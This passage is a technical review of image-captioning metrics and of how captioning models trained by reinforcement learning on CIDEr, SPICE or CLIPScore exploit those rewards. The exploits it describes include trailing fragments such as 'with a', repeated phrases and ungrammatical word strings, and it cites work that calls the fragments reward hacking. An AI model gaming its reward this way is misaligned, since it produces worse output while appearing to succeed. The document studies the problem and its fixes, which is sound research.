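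Each test had 20,000 candidates in four grades of quality. González-Chávez and colleagues sorted them by score and calculated the rank correlation between this order and the intended one. The correlation would be 1 if the two orders agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

| Metric | Words replaced | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
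| METEOR | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| CIDEr | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| SPICE | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CLIPScore | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.81 | 0.28 |

CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore were the best at detecting wrong content but did poorly when only the word order was wrong. BERTScore showed the opposite pattern. It compares the candidate with the references using BERT, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding words, so scrambling a sentence changes the vectors. In the replacement test, BERTScore rated fluent captions of the wrong image above captions of the right image with half their words replaced. González-Chávez and colleagues suggest that it gives more weight to grammar than to accuracy.

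CIDEr's correlation of 0.12 for shuffling is surprisingly low, since three quarters of its score comes from runs of two or more words. This is probably because the test ranks captions of all images together. Some human captions share many more phrases with their references than others do, so a lightly scrambled caption of one image can outscore an intact caption of another. With BLEU-4, many intact captions also score close to zero before any scrambling. Scrambling may still change a caption's CIDEr or BLEU-4 score despite the low correlations. To test this, researchers would have to compare each caption with its own scrambled version.

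*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) reports paired comparisons of this kind for CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC, three metrics that need no references. PAC-S works like CLIPScore, but its embeddings were trained further on a curated set of matching images and texts. UMIC uses a different network, UNITER, trained to tell reference captions from deliberately altered ones.

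Ahmadi and Agrawal built their sentences from VQAv2, a collection of questions and answers about images. A language model turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "The color of the grass is brown." The table gives the share of pairs in which the metric did not score the correct sentence higher than the edited one.

| Edit | Pairs | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
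| Words shuffled | 214,354 | 34.3% | 9.2% | 43.1% |
| Statement negated | 80,530 | 41.4% | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38,383 | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.8% |

CLIPScore therefore ranked the intact sentence first about two times in three, which is better than guessing. But scrambling lowered its mean score only slightly, from 0.469 to 0.450 on a scale that Ahmadi and Agrawal stretched to run from 0 to 1. UMIC's mean fell from 0.400 to 0.211. Neither metric uses references, so their absence does not explain CLIPScore's weak response to scrambling. UMIC's training on altered captions probably accounts for much of the difference.

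Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a similar result for CLIP itself when they tested retrieval with shuffled captions. On COCO, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images with the original captions and for 34.1%, about two thirds as many, with all the words in each caption shuffled.

González-Chávez and colleagues also scored captions from real captioning models. The M² Transformer, which was trained with CIDEr as its reward, scored higher than ConvCap on every metric except BERTScore (0.9375 against 0.9403). Many of its captions seemed incomplete to the researchers, which fits the shuffling test, where BERTScore was the most sensitive to the form of a sentence. However, the gap is small, and the researchers did not count the incomplete captions. BERTScore is also not a reliable measure of overall quality, since it gave ConvCap's captions higher scores than human ones.

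### One wrong word

Several tests leave the sentence fluent and make one detail false. Kilickaya and colleagues tested metrics on 15,548 pairs of correct and incorrect captions for Flickr30K photographs. Just over half of the incorrect captions were copies of the correct one with the main person or the setting replaced at random. The others were captions of different images that had the same kind of person or setting. WMD identified the correct caption 83% of the time, CIDEr 81%, METEOR 79%, ROUGE-L 75%, BLEU 73% and SPICE 65%.

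SPICE did worst where the setting had changed, at 54%, while CIDEr got 83%. Some of these random replacements made little sense. One changed "on a lake" to "on takeoff" in a caption about a man in a small boat.

FOIL is a more controlled test that changes one noun in a COCO caption. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) describes a program that picks a noun used by more than one of the image's caption writers, such as "bicycle", and tries every candidate replacement. It keeps the altered caption that is hardest to detect, as measured with a captioning model trained only on the original captions. On 8,000 of the FOIL images, the metrics scored the true caption above the altered one at these rates.

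| Metric | No references | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | – | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| BLEU-4 | – | 66.2% | 87.0% |
| METEOR | – | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| ROUGE-L | – | 54.6% | 70.4% |
| CIDEr | – | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| CLIPScore | 87.2% | – | – |
| RefCLIPScore | – | 91.0% | 92.6% |

CLIPScore, with no references, did slightly better than CIDEr with one, but CIDEr with four did better than either version of CLIPScore. FOIL replaces nouns that at least two caption writers used, which helps the reference-based metrics. With four references, the true noun is likely to appear in at least one, and CIDEr gives content words like this a high weight. With a single reference, the noun may be missing, and then the true and false captions match the reference about equally well. A model's mistake about something that no reference mentions would be harder to catch with these metrics.

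CLIPScore's 87% on FOIL is far above the 54% implied by Ahmadi and Agrawal's test of wrong answers because the captions contain different kinds of error. FOIL replaces a visible object, while Ahmadi and Agrawal used a question-answering model's mistakes, which tend to be plausible and are often about a colour, a number or the time of day. The correct and incorrect sentences in their test also shared most of their words. On 2,000 of the pairs, the majority of five workers chose wrongly only 15.4% of the time.

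Workers judged 255 of 2,000 generated sentences faulty, and an expert found that 10 of 100 supposedly wrong answers were right. Such noise would also raise the human error rate, so it can't explain why the metrics failed three times as often as people did. A better reason for caution is that few people would write "The color of the grass is brown" as a caption.

In another experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal compared 23,841 sets of four sentences that differed only in the answer. Sentences with the true answer had a mean CLIPScore of 0.501, those with a plausible false answer 0.474 and those with a random answer 0.458. The highest mean, 0.526, went to sentences whose answer was the name of an object in the image, even though they were nonsense. For a picture with a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 and the true sentence 0.405. PAC-S also scored such nonsense above the truth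 on average, but UMIC did not.

CLIPScore also rose with the number of objects named. On 19,412 images, sentences of the form "There is a person" had a mean score of 0.449 when they named one object, 0.512 with two and 0.561 with three. On 24,610 images, the mean was 0.434 for sentences naming a large object and 0.396 for those naming a small one. Ahmadi and Agrawal decline to call these effects good or bad, though a metric that rewards detail should give higher scores to captions that name more objects. The results suggest that CLIPScore depends largely on which visible things a caption names, and much less on what it says about them.

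### Word order that changes the meaning

Some changes in word order make a caption false but leave it grammatical. Two parts of the ARO benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues test whether a model scores the true caption above the false one. The relation part has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute part has 28,748 cases in which two objects swap properties. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 59% of the relation cases, averaged over the kinds of relation, and in 62% of the attribute cases. Guessing would give 50%. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", its accuracy was 49%.

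Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SugarCrepe* that a program could pass tests like ARO without looking at the image, because edited captions can be implausible, such as one that says grass is eating a horse. They tried Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker, neither of which uses the image. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, such text-only models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

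Scrambled captions can be rejected from their text alone, which is a serious flaw in a test of whether a model connects words to a picture. It matters less in a test of fluency, because a fluency measure should be able to reject them that way. An ordinary grammar checker is better than CLIP at spotting scrambled captions, which strengthens the case against using CLIPScore to check fluency. When choosing between a COCO caption and its shuffled version, the CLIP model normally used for CLIPScore picked the original 72% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

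Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe so that the text alone would not reveal which caption was false. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. The researchers then balanced the set so that the text-only models favoured the false caption as often as the true one. Both models score about 50% on the final 7,512 examples. The set excludes shuffled captions because shuffling rarely produces a fluent sentence.

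On SugarCrepe, the same CLIP model chose correctly 91% of the time when the false caption named a wrong object, close to its result on FOIL. It scored 80% for a wrong attribute and 69% for a wrong relation. It scored 61% when the false caption swapped two objects and 64% when it swapped two attributes. People scored 97% or more on every type. None of the 17 CLIP models, including one with 2.5 billion parameters, scored above 68% on swapped objects.

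Newer encoders score somewhat higher on SugarCrepe. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, report overall scores of 78.6% for the original CLIP, 80.2% for MetaCLIP 2 and 84.3% for the best version of SigLIP 2. They doubt that these scores mean much, because SugarCrepe changes only the text. Other benchmarks supply a second image, but it often shows a different scene, with about 97% of the pixels changed.

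Their own benchmark has 1,776 pairs of computer-generated images, each image with its own caption. The images in a pair differ in one thing, such as a tin that is red in one and blue in the other, and on average in 8% of their pixels. An encoder passes a case only if both correct pairings of image and caption have a higher similarity than both incorrect ones. Random similarity scores would meet this condition 16.7% of the time. All 22 encoders scored lower. The original CLIP passed 4.4% of cases, MetaCLIP 2 passed 8.9%, and SigLIP 2, the best of them, passed 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generative model that chose between two options at a time, reached 42.5% on a sample of 200, so some systems can make at least some of these distinctions.

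An encoder can score below chance without favouring the wrong pairings, because it automatically fails any case where one of the two captions has the higher similarity to both images. Delisle and Perona point to such a bias towards certain captions in an older benchmark, where CLIP identified "on" correctly 92% of the time and "under" only 22%. CLIPScore always compares captions of a fixed image, so a general preference for certain words may explain some of its correct choices and some of its errors.

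The encoders passed between 17% and 52% of cases when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed fewer than 6% when two objects swapped colours. They can often detect that a colour is present but not which object has it. Most also scored two or three points lower when the same difference was part of a longer caption. CompoSET's captions are all well formed, so the results don't show whether newer encoders respond more strongly than CLIP to scrambled or unfinished captions.

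### From edited captions to real ones

Captioners rarely write random strings of words. After training on a metric, their typical faults include stopping at "with a" and repeating themselves, but none of the tests above cuts captions short or repeats phrases. A metric that penalizes scrambling doesn't necessarily penalize these faults. For example, BLEU-4 gave the reversed surfboard caption zero but scored the unfinished version above the complete one.

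Attempts to repair CLIP have the same problem. Hsieh and colleagues tested NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained to reject captions with swapped words. It picked the original over a shuffled caption 90% of the time, up from 72%. On SugarCrepe's fluent swaps, it scored 75%, up from 63%, but CLIP reached 71% with ordinary further training on COCO. Most of NegCLIP's improvement was specific to the kind of edit used in its training, so a metric repaired for one fault may still miss another.

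Average sensitivity is also a poor guide to what happens in training, where a caption can offset the penalty for a fault with anything else that raises its score. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's experiment on object names, naming a third object raised a sentence's mean CLIPScore by 0.049, and scrambling the sentence then lowered it by 0.021. The scrambled sentences with three objects therefore scored higher than intact sentences with two (0.540 against 0.512). Self-critical training on such scores would favour adding the third object even if the sentence became scrambled.

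A more sensitive metric reduces this risk but does not remove it. UMIC failed to score the intact sentence above the edited one in only 9.2% of cases, but that is still nearly 20,000 sentences. If these failures share a pattern, such as a particular turn of phrase, a captioner can learn to produce it. The failure rate alone does not show whether such a pattern exists.

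## Captioners trained to maximise CIDEr

Captioners trained on CIDEr learn to stop in the middle of a phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two captioners on COCO by SCST, with CIDEr as the reward. Neither model wrote captions with bad endings before SCST, but afterwards nearly half of their captions ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a".

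The plain model condenses the image into a single vector. The attention model keeps 196 image regions separate and weights them anew for each word. Guo and colleagues scored the captions produced after SCST twice, first as written and then with the bad endings deleted. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Model and training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
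| Plain, cross-entropy | 89.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 0% |
| Plain, CIDEr reward | 101.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 24.6 | 46.4% |
| The same, endings deleted | 96.1 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Attention, cross-entropy | 95.1 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 0% |
| Attention, CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| The same, endings deleted | 100.8 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 0% |

SCST raised the plain model's CIDEr score by 12.0 points. Deleting the broken endings removed 5.7 of those points, so a little under half of the gain came from broken text. The other 6.3 points came from SCST's other changes, which could include naming more of the right objects or using wording closer to the references. The attention model gained 10.6 points from SCST and lost 4.9 of them when the endings were deleted.

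BLEU-4 rose too, although it was not the reward. The endings accounted for 0.9 points of the plain model's 3.2-point gain and 1.5 of the attention model's 3.1. They accounted for the whole METEOR gain, since both models scored lower with the endings deleted than they had before SCST. One metric that counts matching words is therefore a poor check on another.

Deleting an ending changes only the captions that had one, so the average drop of 5.7 points across all captions means that the broken captions lost about 12 points each on average. Some broken captions scored far above the model's average. "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5.

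Guo and colleagues also submitted the attention model's captions to the COCO evaluation server, which compared them with 40 references per image. The model scored 109.3 on CIDEr, and 72.7% of its captions had bad endings. They do not explain why this rate was so much higher than the 43.7% on the public images.

### Blocking the endings during training

Guo and colleagues removed the endings by restricting which words the model could choose. They listed every run of four words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. During SCST, the model could add a word only if that word and the three before it formed a run on the list. This cut the average number of available words from more than 9,000 to 56. The list can block a bad ending only if the end of a caption counts as a word, because "on a" is common in the middle of a sentence and rare only at the end.

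The restricted models produced no bad endings. The plain model had a CIDEr score of 96.7 and the attention model 102.0, slightly higher than the unrestricted models' scores after their bad endings were deleted. Training also took roughly half as long. Using a list of three-word sequences also removed the bad endings, but the CIDEr scores were slightly lower, at 95.1 and 100.4.

In a further version, a small language model trained on COCO captions ruled out improbable next words. The attention model then scored 105.9 with no bad endings, about the same as the unrestricted model's 105.7. On the evaluation server, however, it scored 104.3 against 109.3. The restriction may not fully explain the public result, because Guo and colleagues also changed the sampling so that their models drew ten captions per image and learned from the one with the highest reward.

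Ten volunteers compared captions from the attention model restricted to four-word runs with captions from the unrestricted one. For each of 200 test images, at least five volunteers judged the two captions, which were shown in random order. The restricted model won 400 judgements, tied 349 and lost 251, so it won 61% of those that weren't ties.

The preference is clear but not overwhelming, given how many of the other model's captions were broken. The volunteers chose the better caption overall and did not rate fluency separately. A tie could mean that both captions were good or both were bad. The comparison also leaves out the cross-entropy model, so it does not show whether people would prefer the captions from before SCST.

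### Why the endings appear

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, call the endings reward hacking and attribute them to CIDEr's design. The metric penalises captions that are too short and gives little weight to common phrases. They argue that models learn to pad short captions with common phrases, which avoid the length penalty and may also match a reference.

In one example, a broken caption, "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a", scored 1.80 on CIDEr's unmultiplied scale. A human caption of the same picture, "a modern looking bathroom has a toilet and a sink", scored 1.05.

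Hu and colleagues blame the software instead. Captioning models end each caption with an end-of-sequence token, and programs differ in whether the reward counts this token as a word. To measure the difference, they trained a Transformer captioner with cross-entropy from four random starting points. They then ran SCST twice on each model, once with the token in the reward and once without it. The table gives average CIDEr-D scores.

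| Reward used in SCST | Test images | Validation images | Broken endings (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token counted | 128.9 | 126.9 | None |
| End token left out | 130.9 | 129.8 | 49.6% |
| End token left out, endings deleted | 127.3 | 126.0 | None |

Including the token lowers the score by about 2 points on the test images, with drops of 1.6 to 2.8 points in individual runs. On the validation images, the drop ranged from 2.0 to 4.3 points. Hu and colleagues also retrained three published captioners without the token. One of them, AoANet, gained 3.4 points on the test images and 4.1 on the validation images.

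The lost points came from the broken endings, not from better descriptions. In all four runs, once those endings were deleted, the model trained without the token scored 0.6 to 2.3 points lower on the test images than the model trained with it, so its remaining text matched the references slightly less well.

These runs also test Li and colleagues' account. CIDEr-D has the same length penalty and gives the same low weight to common phrases whether or not the reward counts the end token, but only the model trained with a reward that left out the token wrote bad endings. Those two features are therefore not enough to cause bad endings on their own.

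The omission is also only a partial explanation, because it lets a caption end badly with little loss of score but does not reward the bad ending. The length penalty partly explains why models produce such endings. If a broken caption is as long as a reference, deleting its last two words makes the penalty multiply its CIDEr-D score against that reference by 0.946. If the reference is two words longer than the caption, the factor is 0.846. Through the penalty alone, the deletion could therefore lower a caption's score by 5% to 15% against such references, though it can raise the score against shorter ones.

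Measured losses are in a similar range, at about 12 points per broken caption for Guo and colleagues' plain model and about 7 for Hu and colleagues' Transformer. The remaining incentive comes from the longer word sequences that the stray words complete, as in the surfboard example. Low weights on common phrases explain less, since they limit both the points a fragment can gain and the points it can lose.

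The two accounts are compatible. The extra words raise the score through length and partial matches, and leaving out the end token removes the penalty for ending a caption on them. The token matters more in practice, because including it stopped the broken endings without any change to the metric's length penalty or weights. It has to be included in both the captions being scored and the reference counts used to calculate word rarity. Hu and colleagues found that broken endings returned, with lower scores, when only one of the two included it.

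Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Rennie and colleagues reported in 2016 that counting the token "completely resolved" the problem of broken endings. Their simplest model still rose from 90.9 to 106.3 CIDEr with the token included, a larger gain than Guo and colleagues' plain model made with its broken endings. The models differed in other ways, but a large gain evidently does not require broken text. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) describes captions such as "a woman is talking to a" and reports that adding the token to the references prevented most of them.

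Guo and colleagues do not say whether their reward counted the token. Their rate of 46.4% is close to the 49.6% in Hu and colleagues' runs without it, which suggests that they left it out. This evidence is indirect, and the public code that Guo and colleagues built on counted the token in the later version that Hu and colleagues inspected.

Neither account fully explains a result from captioners that write to a requested length. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) reports that SCST raised their CIDEr scores but made their captions less fluent, with endings such as "with a" and repetitions such as "a a". A model with a fixed length cannot add words to avoid a length penalty. It may instead reach the limit mid-phrase, or its reward may have left out the end token.

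### The effect on published comparisons

The fix was public from 2016, but many later projects did not use it. Hu and colleagues checked 25 captioning papers from 2018 to 2022. Twelve counted the end token or published full results that allowed a check, eight left the token out, and the code for five was unavailable. One of the eight was the M² Transformer, whose captions often looked incomplete to González-Chávez and colleagues.

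The difference is large enough to change a ranking. AoANet, from 2019, scored 127.6 on the test images with the token and 131.0 without it. X-Transformer, from 2020, scored 131.8 with the token, so leaving the token out of AoANet alone would have closed most of the gap. A few printed examples would not reveal the problem, because about half of an affected model's captions end normally.

Hu and colleagues released SacreEOS, a software library that generates a short label showing how a project's reward handled the token. They do not call either choice correct. Researchers who know about the problem have to choose between lower scores and worse captions. Others may copy the higher-scoring code without knowing about the problem. A later comparison of six rewards also found endings of this kind, at rates of 24.7% and 32.3%.

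Li and colleagues tried to prevent the endings by keeping human captions in the second stage of training. Adding the two objectives together was not enough, since the model still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a". They then used meta-learning, which looks for parameters from which a model can adapt quickly to several tasks. At each update, the program takes one trial step towards the human captions and a separate one towards a higher reward. It then measures the slope of each objective after its trial step and uses both slopes to update the actual model.

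The meta-learning model finished the sentence with "and a shower". Its CIDEr score was 121.0, against 120.4 for reinforcement learning alone, so in this case better supervision did not lower the score. Li and colleagues do not report how often either model wrote a bad ending.

### SPICE as a reward, and the addition of CIDEr

Given the bad endings, another metric might make a better reward than CIDEr. Rennie and colleagues trained their simplest captioner on each of four metrics in turn.

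| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each reward gave the best score on its own metric. The METEOR reward lowered scores on the other three, while the CIDEr reward improved all four substantially, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on CIDEr. But all four metrics compare a caption's words with the same references, so their agreement is weak evidence of fluency.

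Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, turned to SPICE because it agreed better with human ratings of existing captions. They also changed training to estimate how much each choice of word contributes, rather than giving every word in a caption the same weight. To make this estimate, their program completes the caption several times from each word onwards and averages the scores.

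Training on SPICE alone produced long captions full of repeated phrases. The caption for a man looking at a book included "with a laptop computer on top of a table with a laptop computer". Another described a bus on a city street and then mentioned a street three more times. All four printed examples are exactly 30 words long, the length at which the program cut captions off, so the model had apparently not learned to end its captions.

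SPICE allows this because, as Li and colleagues note, it does not penalise a caption for repeating an object, attribute or relation. A longer caption is more likely to include something the references mention, and repeating "on the street" barely lowers the score. Anderson and colleagues had worried about this failure when they introduced SPICE, and it occurred as soon as a captioner was trained on the metric.

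Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric should give high scores to the captions people like, and only to those. SPICE gives those captions high scores, but it also gives high scores to captions people don't like.

The proposed solution, SPIDEr, adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight. SPICE is meant to keep the caption faithful to the image, and CIDEr to keep it fluent. CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping discourage the faults that SPICE training produced, but they don't guarantee a complete sentence, as the bad endings show.

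Li and colleagues expected SPICE to discourage bad endings by treating them as relations that match nothing in the references. However, their captioner trained on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE still produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". Adding SPICE to the reward therefore doesn't remove the need to count the end token.

Liu and colleagues used human raters to compare models trained with cross-entropy, SPIDEr, and a weighted mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three raters graded each caption for 492 COCO test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. They rated 38% of the cross-entropy model's captions better than "bad". The models trained on the other two rewards did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the mixture by four percentage points, although the mixture had scored higher on the COCO server (101.3 CIDEr-D against 100.0). In a separate check, raters graded 87% of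 human captions better than "bad".

The published version of Liu and colleagues' paper adds that the mixture mostly moved captions from "bad" to "okay" and "good", while SPIDEr moved more of them to "excellent". Training on metrics therefore improved these captions overall, as judged by people who saw the images. This is evidence that a reward based on references doesn't always make captions worse.

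The result is weaker evidence about fluency. According to the 2016 version, raters were told to consider fluency, but the printed definitions of the four grades cover only whether the caption describes the main contents of the image correctly, specifically and completely. Raters also did not see captions from models trained on CIDEr alone or SPICE alone, so the result shows that they preferred SPIDEr to the mixture, but not how much of that preference was due to CIDEr's effect on the language.

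### The same caption for different images

Training on CIDEr can also reduce lexical diversity, even if every caption is fluent. Li and colleagues give an example in which their model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "a dog jumping in the air to catch a frisbee" for two photographs, one with the frisbee in the air and the other with it in the dog's mouth.

The same sentence, used for both pictures, received a reward (the sum of CIDEr and SPICE) of 1.85 for the first and 3.29 for the second, a total of 5.14. A model trained on human captions wrote a different sentence for each picture and scored 1.97 and 2.73, a lower total of 4.70.

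An overlap score cannot register the repetition, because it compares each caption only with the references for its own image. For N images, the score that papers report is usually

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_i, S_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the caption of image $i$ and $S_i$ is its set of references. No term contains two candidate captions. Even BLEU, with its pooled counts, matches each caption only against its own references.

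CIDEr's extra weight for rare phrases does not solve this. The metric measures rarity in the human references, so a phrase keeps its value however often the captioner uses it. CIDEr also favours consensus, which works against details that only one writer noticed. Stefanini and colleagues go further, saying that the standard metrics work against novel and varied captions.

The same reasoning applies to several captions of one image. If a model writes caption $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and receives reward $r(c)$, its expected reward is

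$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) \le \max_c r(c)$$

A captioner trained to maximise CIDEr gets the highest reward by always writing the highest-scoring caption. The reward does not favour spreading probability over several good captions, as *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) points out. That paper adds a term that compares each pair of sampled captions, so that a set of near copies gets a lower reward.

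### How much diversity the training costs

Guo and colleagues found that 59.3% of the captions from their attention model trained on CIDEr did not occur in the training data. The share was higher for the restricted version, at 77.8%, even though that version could use only common four-word runs.

Both models were trained on CIDEr, so the comparison does not show how SCST affected diversity. Also, a broken caption that ends in "with a" will usually count as new, because people rarely end captions that way. If Guo and colleagues left these endings in place, the 59.3% overstates how often the model described something new.

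*Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) provides the missing comparison with cross-entropy training. It counts how many different words and captions three captioners produced on COCO's 5,000-image evaluation split. Att2in is an attention model by Rennie and colleagues, and Up-Down is a later model that attends to detected objects.

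| Captioner | Distinct words, cross-entropy | Distinct words, CIDEr reward | Distinct captions, cross-entropy | Distinct captions, CIDEr reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 689 | 445 | 2,845 | 2,524 |
| Up-Down | 878 | 577 | 3,126 | 3,103 |
| Transformer | 935 | 753 | 3,599 | 3,433 |

CIDEr training shrank the vocabulary by about a third in the two older models and by a fifth in the Transformer. The number of different captions fell much less, by 1% to 11%. Repetition was already a problem with cross-entropy training, where even the best model produced only 3,599 different captions.

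Honda and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the way reinforcement learning samples captions, which makes it a limit of the training method as well as of the metric. A cross-entropy model already gives common words too much probability. SCST can reward only words that the model samples, so common words receive most of the reinforcement and become even more probable. A rare word may fit the picture and have a high weight in CIDEr, but it gets little or no reinforcement if the model almost never samples it.

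A smaller vocabulary can make captions less specific. Honda and colleagues show four images for which the Transformer produced the same caption, partly because words such as "docked" never appeared in its output. To measure specificity, they gave each caption to a separate retrieval model and checked whether it ranked the right image first. It did so for 19.0% of Att2in's captions after cross-entropy training and 16.3% after CIDEr training. For Up-Down, the figures were 21.8% and 21.1%.

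Li and colleagues report a much larger drop, from 55.6% to 38.9%. Their test ranks the images by the captioner's own probabilities, not those of a separate model. Their comparison model was also trained to give a caption a lower probability when paired with the wrong image, unlike an ordinary cross-entropy model. That objective favours distinctive captions, so the drop probably overstates the effect of CIDEr training.

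### Variety among captions of one image

*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) sampled ten captions per image from the captioning model Att2in. The ten were nearly always completely different after cross-entropy training, but almost always the same after CIDEr training.

To measure this, Wang and Chan compute the CIDEr similarity of every pair in a set of $m$ captions, scaled so that identical captions score 1. They put the similarities in a matrix and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$, which show how far the captions share a single pattern of phrases. The diversity score, Self-CIDEr, is

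$$\text{div} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

The diversity measure is 0 if all the captions are identical and 1 if they have no weighted phrases in common. Two captions with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, and a diversity of 0.66. On sets of captions for 100 images, the measure correlated at 0.62 with people's ratings of diversity.

More diverse captions are not always better. The varied captions from the cross-entropy model included wrong words, and some were less accurate or less fluent. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) shows that a cross-entropy model can easily gain variety and lose accuracy when the sampling temperature is raised, which makes improbable words more likely. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased one model's vocabulary from 1,683 to 4,875 words and its share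 of new captions from 75.6% to 98.7%, but lowered METEOR from 0.260 to 0.214.

Luo and Shakhnarovich checked whether a higher temperature could restore the variety that CIDEr training removes. It made the captions more varied, but they were less accurate than the cross-entropy model's captions at the same level of diversity. This held in every setting they tried, including several other ways of choosing words. They suggest that CIDEr training concentrates probability on a few words and leaves the ranking of the rest unreliable, so a higher temperature brings in bad words along with good ones.

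Changing the training works better than changing the sampling. Wang and Chan combined the cross-entropy loss with the CIDEr reward and varied the reward's weight. Increasing the weight raised CIDEr scores and reduced diversity, and an intermediate weight brought the model closer to human captions on the two measures together. They also tried rewarding captions that let a retrieval model identify the image. This increased the vocabulary, but when the reward's weight was too high, the model began to repeat distinctive words.

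Honda and colleagues instead repaired models already trained on CIDEr. They made a single pass through the human captions, adjusting only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. One version gave extra weight to words that the CIDEr-trained model assigned low probability. The Transformer's vocabulary rose from 753 to 1,776 words, and the retrieval model ranked the right image first for 32.5% of captions, up from 26.6%.

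CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 75.0 to 75.8. Overlap scores such as CIDEr tend to fall when captions use words missing from the references. Despite the lower CIDEr score, the captions identified their images better than before, and Honda and colleagues found no loss of overall quality in a human evaluation.

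## Captioners trained to maximise CLIPScore

A captioner trained with CLIPScore as its only reward can raise its score while its sentences become ungrammatical. Cho, Yoon and colleagues found this in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). They chose CLIPScore to get more specific captions, because it can reward a detail that no reference mentions.

Cho and colleagues trained a Transformer captioner on COCO with cross-entropy for 15 passes through the data, then continued for 25 more with each of four rewards. They used a form of SCST that replaces the randomly sampled caption with one from beam search, which keeps several probable partial captions at each step. The last column of the table shows how often a CLIP model, given only the caption, ranked the right image first.

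| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.3 | 32.5 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 38.2 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore reward | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 37.7 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 71.0 | 16.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore alone nearly doubled the retrieval rate, raising it above the 29.5% for human reference captions, while CIDEr fell by nine tenths and BLEU-4 by four fifths. The same version of CLIP ranked the images and computed the CLIPScores in the table, so a caption that exploits a weakness in CLIP can do well on both. The higher retrieval rate therefore doesn't show that the captions are better than human ones.

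### What the captions look like

For a photograph of aircraft seen through an airport window, the model trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The model trained on CLIPScore mentioned rows of parked planes and fog, then ended with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". It ended its captions for a picture of elephants and one of a man cycling past a train with "motion stance ear stance", which describes neither picture.

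Six of the seven printed captions from this model are 20 words long, and the other has 19. Most of them probably ran on until the program cut them off, as captions from the model trained on SPICE did.

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) found that the same model repeated 5.6 single words per caption on average, compared with 1.5 for a similar captioner they trained with cross-entropy.

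### Why the overlap scores fell

CIDEr and BLEU-4 drop both because the language is broken and because a caption can mention correct details that the references leave out. For example, the version trained with a grammar score included "with a blue sign" in its caption for a street scene with cyclists. None of the five references mentions a sign, so both metrics count the phrase as a mismatch.

Both causes also make captions longer, which CIDEr-D penalises. The airport caption has 20 words, while its references have 8 to 11. The length penalty alone, averaged over the five references, would multiply its score by about 0.23.

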